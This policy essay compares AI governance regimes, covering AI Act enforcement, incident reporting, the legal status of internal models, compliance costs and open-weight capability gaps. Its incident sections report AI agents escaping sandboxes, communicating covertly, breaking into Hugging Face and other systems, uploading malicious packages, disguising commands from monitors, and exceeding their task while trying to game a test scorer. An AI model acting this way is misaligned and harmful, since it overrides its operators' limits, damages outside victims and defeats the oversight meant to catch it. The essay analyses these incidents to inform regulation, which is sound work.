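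Martino Lena finds similar choices inside the tests. When GPT-6 Astra refused to do a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious because it made the model look more dangerous. A less cautious developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that each developer has to explain its choices and outsiders can compare them. The list would not set a standard, but it would make unusually lenient choices easier to spot.

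### Four months of AI Act enforcement

The AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler says the AI Office had been very cooperative until then. In its requests, the Commission assumed that providers had used the time to prepare their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their heavier duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it a source of information other than the companies.

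The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright. The copyright questions went particularly to providers that had not published a summary of their training content, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The summary had been legally required for a year by then, so some companies had evidently ignored even a simple duty while nobody could fine them for it.

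The Commission's tone sharpened after a series of incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

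In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The questions were sensible, but they show that three months after it began enforcing the rules, the Commission still depended on the companies to tell it the number of incidents.

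### An attack that outsiders traced

An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, shows why that is a problem. In May 2026, somebody uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it, and its maintainers had to stop accepting new accounts. In September, three outside researchers published evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had very likely uploaded the packages.

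The software developer Simon Willison summarised the evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or their authors' details. The packages also retrieved files in much the same way as agents that had misused several abandoned wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Many collected public data from British government websites, perhaps as part of a research task. Some tried to steal the keys that developers use to access their accounts, through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until more than two months later.

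The researchers said that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI was investigating their report, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). If the researchers are right, Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems.

Each possibility would call for a different remedy. A larger fine for failing to report might persuade a company to disclose an incident it knows about, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. To address unnoticed incidents, the law would need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did. In May, the AI Act already required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, though not to the victim, and the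 Commission could not yet fine them for not doing so. OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv, but that attack would have been difficult to hide because the victim was well known and could investigate for itself.

### Who verifies the companies' answers

In an open letter in November, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to fully enforce the rules. According to Uuk's newsletter, they want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including compute figures and test results.

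The letter is right about the main weakness, which is that a provider that understates its training compute may never come under the heavier duties, much as employers in New York could decide that the hiring law did not cover them. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, but its 36-person evaluation unit would have more than 30 companies to check. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. These teams could check records and question staff directly, though they would need to stay independent of the companies they watch.

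After four months, it is too soon to call the enforcement a failure. An investigation has to begin with questions, and the Commission has gone back to companies whose answers did not satisfy it. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so they have no record yet. They include fundamental rights assessments, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these until 15 January 2027. A standard template will make the assessments easier to compare, but this will help only if somebody reads them. Gujarat's regulator received audits every year but reviewed most of them as a formality because it did not believe their findings.

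### Pay, checks and penalties

The reform in Gujarat worked after factories lost control over who audited them, an independent agency started checking the auditors, and auditors began to lose money for inaccurate reports. In New York, employers chose and paid their auditors, could keep bad results private and had little reason to expect a fine. Factories improved under the American planning laws even though they wrote their own plans. But they also had to report their releases, so a regulator could compare the plans with the figures, and many of the improvements probably saved money.

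The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire government-licensed verifiers. Gujarat's auditors also needed the regulator's approval and could lose it, but 29% of their audits were still falsely reassuring. The threat of losing a licence is weak if nobody repeats the evaluator's work. Anthropic's suggestion that the government could assign the best evaluators at random is closer to what succeeded in Gujarat. Legislators could add a central fund, paid for by a levy on developers, and have CAISI or the AI Office repeat some tests without warning.

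Penalties also have to be large enough for the companies concerned. In the earlier example of a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act was €300 million. Suppose that reporting a weakness in a new model would delay its release and cost the company €50 million. If the company thinks only about money, even the maximum fine will make it report the weakness only if the chance of having to pay is greater than:

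€50 million / €300 million ≈ 17%

A company that expects only written questions from the AI Office might put the chance lower than that. Regular, unannounced checks would raise it without any change in the law. They would also protect honest companies, which otherwise lose sales to competitors that conceal their problems.

Gujarat had set a legal limit for each pollutant, so an honest reading was enough to show that a factory had broken the law. AI regulators lack this advantage. Developers mostly write their own frameworks, so an honest evaluator may find no breach at a company with lenient rules.

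## Whether the rules reach models before release

Even a strict, well-enforced duty cannot prevent harm that happens before it takes effect. Use-based rules take effect when somebody uses an AI system, for instance when an employer starts ranking applicants with it. Product law, which the AI Act largely follows, takes effect when a company places a product on the market. A capability test before release comes somewhat earlier, once the model exists and its developer wants to release it. Entity-based rules can apply at every stage of a model's development because they depend on the company rather than the model's stage.

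Whether rules apply before release matters little for most products, because they rarely harm outsiders before they are sold. But AI developers use their models before selling them. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Some models never leave the company. Models under test have also begun to harm outsiders. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents, the best documented of which is the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed.

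### The Hugging Face break-in

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. But on 12 May one of them left a message for others in an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and on 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed such activity in late May. According to OpenAI, the managers who dealt with an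 outage of the service in early July did not know how significant it was. They had the service repaired, which erased the messages, and the company resumed its security tests.

The test that led to the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to the versions customers use. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

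Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they set up a new message board, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. On 11 July agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR estimates about 700 agents took part. They ran their own code on dozens of the platform's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for other systems. Over the following week, agents took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

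When it first disclosed its role, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in, while others refused.

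METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The disguises were small in scale, but they matter for any law that relies on a developer's logs, because the logs may be wrong even if the developer is honest.

METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, though it covers less. Three people spent six days at the company, studied mainly the week of 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR's remit did not include the warning signs from May's training runs or OpenAI's own response, so the public account of what OpenAI missed comes mainly from OpenAI.

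### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent first reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
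| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself but did not know which model was responsible when it went public, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI took ten days from the break-in to identify its own agents as the source and tell Hugging Face.

The earlier delay mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. The first unauthorised internet access came 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It now estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. A duty to act on what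 staff had already seen might therefore have given OpenAI six weeks' warning, compared with a day from a duty to monitor tests.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A developer has little chance of hiding an attack that the victim has already detected and published, but a victim that notices nothing may depend entirely on the developer's willingness to tell it.

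A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. But the AI Act requires a report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU, so its reporting duty would probably not have helped Australia even if OpenAI had followed it perfectly.

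### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody sells?

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the risks of its research model during training. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release.

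Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the definitions behind this doubt. They support the following argument:

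1. The duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a provider of a model is someone who places it on the market.
2. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.
3. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
4. Therefore a developer has no duties for a model that stays in the laboratory.

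The Commission's answer works well for a model that a company eventually sells. The provider must look back over that model's whole life, including its training. Pistillo, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes the provider's duties before release from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. There may never be a sale to bring an internal model under the Act.

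During training, however, nobody can be sure whether a model will be released. If the duties depended on a later decision to sell it, a developer could not know at the time whether it was breaking the law. OpenAI, for example, called the main model a "pre-release model" on 21 July and, a week later, an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. The second description may have corrected the first. But on the narrow reading of the Act, the first would suggest that OpenAI had duties for the model and the second that it had none. Under that reading, a developer could avoid those duties by describing its most dangerous experiments as research.

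The Act can arguably be read more widely. It covers providers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. Pistillo argues that a company can therefore come under the Act by using its own system internally. This argument applies to systems, not models as such, though an agent with tools and a sandbox would seem to be a system. It also requires that the system, or at least its output, be used in the EU, which may be hard to show for a test run in America.

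Two exceptions limit this reading. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. To reconcile these provisions, Pistillo proposes reading the Act to cover internal use in general, but not purely scientific uses or the testing that comes before internal use. On that reading, the Act would probably cover an unreleased model that a company used in its legal department. It might not cover the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was testing the model when the attack happened.

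In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a September article for the legal website Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Andrš notes that the question matters more as developers use AI to build its successors, since a company may keep its most capable model for that work. If the Act applied only to released models, it would not cover such a model while the company kept it in-house.

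The Commission may be able to act against OpenAI without settling whether the rules reach models before release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI contrasted it with the "pre-release" model and later said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved, so GPT-5.6 Sol was evidently already on sale. If OpenAI was selling it in the EU, the duties for models with systemic risk would cover it even on the narrow reading. This is an inference, and OpenAI could reply that the experiment was research even though it used a commercial model.

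### Reports, investigations and fines

The duty to report covers only serious incidents. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines these as incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack might qualify because it harmed property or exposed private data. The unauthorised internet access in May probably would not, because it had not yet caused any such harm. Regulators would then not have heard about this warning sign, which came six weeks before the attack.

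Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the requirement may not cover future incidents. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due between 22 July and 4 August. If the Commission official's account is right and OpenAI's first message contained what the Code requires, the company met even the earlier deadline.

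Officials have been less open about the timing of other reports. In the spring, OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. OpenAI later reported this to the Commission, which would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

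In its first formal requests for information, in August, the Commission asked providers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. The Commission seems prepared to test that view. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

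OpenAI could also argue that the break-in happened three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine a provider for conduct from before that date. The Commission could avoid the problem by relying on failures that continued into August.

Taking a model off the market would achieve little in such a case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. OpenAI did withdraw the research model. Pandit would rather regulators clarify what they can require in future, such as cutting off models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

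### The American restrictions of June 2026

American officials acted much faster, and without a law written for the purpose. The White House put the National Security Agency in charge of its voluntary review of models' hacking ability. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguarded model of the same class as Mythos Preview.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, because of a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public entirely, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI called the result a "de facto" licensing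 scheme.

Neither restriction kept its developer out of the market for long. OpenAI had evidently released GPT-5.6 Sol by 21 July, when it distinguished that model from one it had not released. By November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was among the strongest models available to the public. But the practice of holding models back continued, and in August ARI was still complaining that officials had not specified their criteria.

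This approach had the advantage of speed. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas the Commission had not opened a formal investigation nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe, since suspending a product takes less evidence than proving that a company broke the law. But if Fable 5 really was dangerous, an order in September would have done little good.

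The lack of criteria caused problems that the need to act quickly does not justify. A developer that doesn't know why officials blocked its model can't tell what safeguards would satisfy them. Its competitors can't tell whether officials will treat them the same way, and the public can't tell whether a restriction ended because the model became safer or because the company lobbied well. Bullock leaves open whether the Fable 5 decision was wise but objects that the government gave Anthropic no due process and used powers designed for other purposes, some of them legally questionable. ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting a model.

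Officials could have such a procedure and still act quickly if the review came after the order. Under ARI's later plan, which includes 72-hour emergency orders and court review, the government could stop a dangerous model on the first day but would soon have to give its reasons to a judge.

Controls on release also did not cover what was happening inside OpenAI. In June, while officials were asking the company to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI's research agents already had unauthorised access to the internet. A block on release would not have applied to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because it was not awaiting release.

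### One case under four regimes

The table applies four kinds of rule to that internal research model. No court or regulator has ruled on any of these answers.

| Regime | Would it have applied? | From when? | What could it have required? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based rules, as for the AI Act's high-risk systems | No | Only once someone put the model to a listed use | Nothing before the attack | Inference from the list of uses |
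| AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Disputed | From the start of training, on the Commission's reading | Risk assessment, risk reduction, security and an incident report | The Commission has stated its general view; applying it to this model is inference |
| Company-based rules, as in California's SB 53 | Probably | From January 2026, including internal use | A safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use | The duty is in the statute; applying it to this case is inference |
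| Capability test before release | No | Only if OpenAI had decided to release the model | Nothing for this model | Inference |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include testing one's own model. Legislators could add security tests of AI agents to the list, but they would have had to anticipate them before July. A law that only punished harmful acts would also have been hard to apply. A human who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes, according to Huxiu's commentary, but prosecutors usually need to show that somebody intended the act. Civil liability could still apply afterwards. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. The courts would then have to decide whether that defence is enough, or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent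 the product from leaving its control.

Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, OpenAI would have had to consider loss of control from the start. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which allows a company to continue developing a model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. The discovery in late May that agents were getting onto the internet should then have led to a new assessment, and perhaps to a halt in training, though this is an inference about what the duty required. The Commission could not have enforced this duty in May, and would have known about the problem only if OpenAI had told it.

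California's SB 53 avoids the dispute over release because it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes. OpenAI almost certainly meets both of the law's thresholds. But the law sets such a high bar for catastrophe that OpenAI could have decided a break-in at another company fell well below it. A company-based law with a broader aim, such as the strict versions Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, could have required secure sandboxes, constant monitoring and a named manager with the power to stop a test.

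Congress could also weaken this kind of protection. The Great American AI Act draft would have temporarily overridden state laws on model development. As Bullock notes, the draft defined development to include training and evaluation before deployment. The override would therefore have covered the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

A pre-release capability test would have come too late for a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Amodei's November proposal would go further by letting government block the training and internal use of models. But the attack happened during a capability test, and testing a model without its safeguards is dangerous. OpenAI later found that using the normal ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

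A law that requires such tests therefore also needs rules on how to run them. OpenAI has adopted some of its own since the attack. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A legislature could make rules like these binding and require logs to be stored where the agents cannot alter them. Whether the rules apply would have to depend on the company, its planned compute or the ability of its previous models, because the tests are meant to measure the new model's ability.

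## Costs, competition and who is covered

What triggers a rule also determines which companies pay to comply with it. A use-based rule covers every company that sells or uses AI for a listed purpose, which may be tens of thousands of firms. Rules on frontier developers cover far fewer. Even under the AI Act's model rules, the Commission sent its first requests for information to only about 30 companies.

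### What a high-risk system costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of the high-risk duties for an average system, which it assumed would cost €170,000 to develop. It worked out how many hours each duty would take and multiplied the hours by average wages.

| Duty | Who pays | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Managing data | Provider | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | Provider | €4,390 |
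| Information for users | Provider | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Provider, unless it already follows good practice | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | Deployer, every year | €7,764 |

The Commission left accuracy and robustness out of its main figure because a product has to work to sell. The other three provider duties together cost €10,780. The Commission expected providers to do about a third of that work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of the development cost. An outside assessment, where needed, would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated the total cost to providers at €100 million to €500 million in 2025, assuming that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

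A think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, came up with a far larger figure. It wrote that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, called this factually incorrect. It suspected that the think tank had multiplied the study's highest cost estimate by all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic fits, since the Commission's highest forecasts for those years add up to €182 billion:

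0.17 × €182 billion ≈ €31 billion

But that estimate includes compliance costs for every AI system, even film recommenders and spam filters, when the duties apply only to high-risk systems. If 5% to 15% of the investment goes into high-risk systems, the same method gives €1.5 billion to €4.6 billion over the five years.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller, the think tank's author, included this cost, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had such a system. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) confirms that the Commission excluded some of the cost categories in its own supporting study.

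Each side may be right about different companies. A maker of surgical robots already has a quality management system, but a new firm selling software to rank job applicants may not. By the Commission's figures, the average small or medium-sized business produces €174,000 of added value a year, so a €200,000 system would cost more than that. The 2026 amendment, which lets such businesses meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, was worth more to them than any saving on the smaller items.

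The amendment also raises doubts about the original estimate. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected savings of at least €225 million a year from its proposals to simplify technical documentation and other duties for somewhat larger companies. That is more than the low end of its 2021 estimate for all providers' costs under the high-risk rules. The two figures may count different things, but if they are comparable, either the 2021 estimate was too low or the expected saving is too high. Nobody can check either against experience yet, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out a plan to evaluate the Act in 2029.

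### What companies expect

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) studied how companies were preparing for the Act. Their report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in the autumn of 2025. Most of the companies supported the Act's aims, but paperwork was among their most consistent complaints. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the required conformity assessment overlapped with existing German banking rules. An interviewee at the forklift maker Jungheinrich was less worried about writing 20 or 50 documents than about keeping them up to date.

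Small companies expected to suffer most because they have no legal department. The head of a health technology start-up said that a firm in its field has to hire a regulatory officer on the first day, along with its chief technology officer. According to the Commission's figures, a €7,000 cost is about 10% of the annual added value of a business with fewer than ten employees, but 0.01% of a large company's.

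The law began to affect companies before its duties applied. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that they were avoiding high-risk products, and that nervous customers preferred big suppliers, assuming these were more likely to comply. Firms that prepared early were losing out to those that ignored the law, since no authority was yet enforcing it.

The head of research at Empion, which makes recruitment software, said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that much of the documentation was good engineering practice anyway, but in the same interview said that full compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies. Civil society groups doubted that the Act would stifle innovation. One asked whom that innovation would serve, and another pointed out that companies had helped to cause the delays they now cited as a reason for postponement. A campaigner suggested sparing small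 and medium-sized firms strict enforcement for the first two years, which would address the most serious complaint without suspending the law for everyone else.

The interviews are better evidence of where the burden falls than of how large it is. The companies were describing duties that had not yet taken effect, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks.

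### A job advertisement in Texas

Use-based rules become more expensive when legislators define the use loosely. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance, healthcare and other services. At least a dozen other states had proposals with the same basic framework.

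The problem was that "decision" covered any small choice that materially affected the larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write both documents before posting it. The same could apply to an employer that used a chatbot to draft the job description. Courts might reject such readings as absurd, but until they did, employers would not know whether they had to write the documents.

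The business in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example would probably have had no duties under the bill, which by their own account exempted users that counted as small businesses under federal rules. The example does work for a larger employer, such as a chain of care homes. The drafting problem is easier to fix than they suggest. The AI Act also lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use, but it places most of the duties on the company that builds the tool and doesn't require an ordinary private employer to write an impact assessment.

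Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if every use of AI needs legal approval, senior managers will decide how the whole firm uses it, and employees will stop trying things out. No estimate of paperwork costs includes this effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it.

### Many small bills or a few large ones

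A rough comparison shows how differently the two kinds of rule spread their costs. Suppose a region has 5,000 high-risk systems with ten business customers each, and ten frontier developers sell there. The costs for high-risk systems are rounded from the Commission's estimates. The €30 million for each frontier developer is an assumption, which would cover 60 specialists at €300,000 each and €12 million for outside audits and computing.

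| | Rules on high-risk uses | Rules on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | 50,000 deployers, and the providers of 5,000 systems | 10 developers |
| Cost to each | €7,000 a year for a deployer; €7,000 per system for a provider | €30 million a year |
| Total in the first year | €350 million + €35 million = €385 million | €300 million |
| Relative burden | 4% of an average smaller firm's added value | 3% of a €1 billion AI budget, or 0.2% of a €15 billion one |

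The totals are similar, and they would be equal if each developer paid €38.5 million. Most of the cost of the use-based rules falls on deployers, so it depends heavily on how broadly the law defines a use. If a definition like the one in Texas doubled the number of deployers, it would add €350 million a year. A developer can pass on its costs more easily than a deployer can. With 100 million paying customers, it could recover €30 million by charging each of them 30 cents more a year. A care home that has to supervise one scheduling tool can share the cost only with its residents.

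For frontier developers, delay could cost much more than compliance staff. If a developer expects a new model to earn €4 billion a year, a three-month wait for approval would postpone €1 billion of revenue, more than 30 times the assumed compliance bill. The cost of frontier rules therefore depends mostly on whether they can delay a release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft act relies on disclosure and audits instead of approval before release. Its costs would therefore stay near the low end of the range.

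A legislator can't simply choose the cheaper column, because the two kinds of rule protect against different harms.

### Thresholds, licences and local firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the high spending threshold they favour would reduce the pressure towards a market with only a few large companies. This seems right for direct costs, since a start-up below their sample threshold of $1 billion a year would pay nothing. The revenue thresholds in American state laws have a similar effect. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to providers of every size. The Commission decided against exempting small firms because a few programmers can write software that affects millions of people.

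With a single threshold, compliance costs jump when a lab crosses it. In the example above, a lab that raised its research spending from €990 million to €1.01 billion would spend €20 million more on research and €30 million more on compliance. Some labs would keep their spending just below the threshold to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act makes that less likely by adding duties in three steps.

Licensing would favour established companies even if everyone paid the same fee, because waiting costs a newcomer more. If approval takes six months, a start-up that spends €200 million a year and has nothing else to sell must find €100 million to survive the wait, while an established competitor keeps selling its previous model. A shorter wait would reduce this effect, so a deadline for the regulator would help, and an opponent of a two-year licensing process may not object to a two-week one.

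Governance duties can favour incumbents too, as the customers who turned to big suppliers suggest. The Commission had instead predicted that little-known firms would gain most from the Act, because customers already trust the famous ones. That could still happen once small companies can show that they meet an official standard. Most of those standards do not exist yet, and customers have been using a supplier's size as a substitute.

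France and Germany have campaigned to raise the AI Act's compute threshold to spare local firms, so competition between countries is also at issue. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission did not want to tie the change to its broader simplification of digital law. The French company Mistral is an obvious candidate for relief. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that, by outside estimates, Mistral has not trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. If its largest models are above 10^25 FLOP, raising the threshold tenfold would free it from the heavier duties while its biggest American competitors stayed covered.

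There are also sound technical reasons to revise the threshold, so the two governments could be right whatever their motive. But being European doesn't make a model less dangerous. Officials who want to help local firms could pay for the firms' model evaluations. This would cost the public money, but the models would still be tested.

### What a few months are worth

Rules on frontier developers may also fail to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight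 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated the gap a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before publishing it by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-percentage-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

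The result suggests that open developers may not be able to remove a dangerous ability by leaving out the obvious texts. A model that is good at programming in general can evidently work out much of what was omitted. More thorough filtering might work better, but it could also make the model worse at helping defenders find flaws. Because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, users can also try to train the missing material back in.

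If an open model will have the same ability six months later, restricting the closed one only buys time. Defenders can use that time. Suppose that a frontier model can exploit a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals run, and that each month 10% of the hospitals still exposed repair it. After six months the number still exposed is:

1,000 × 0.9^6 ≈ 531

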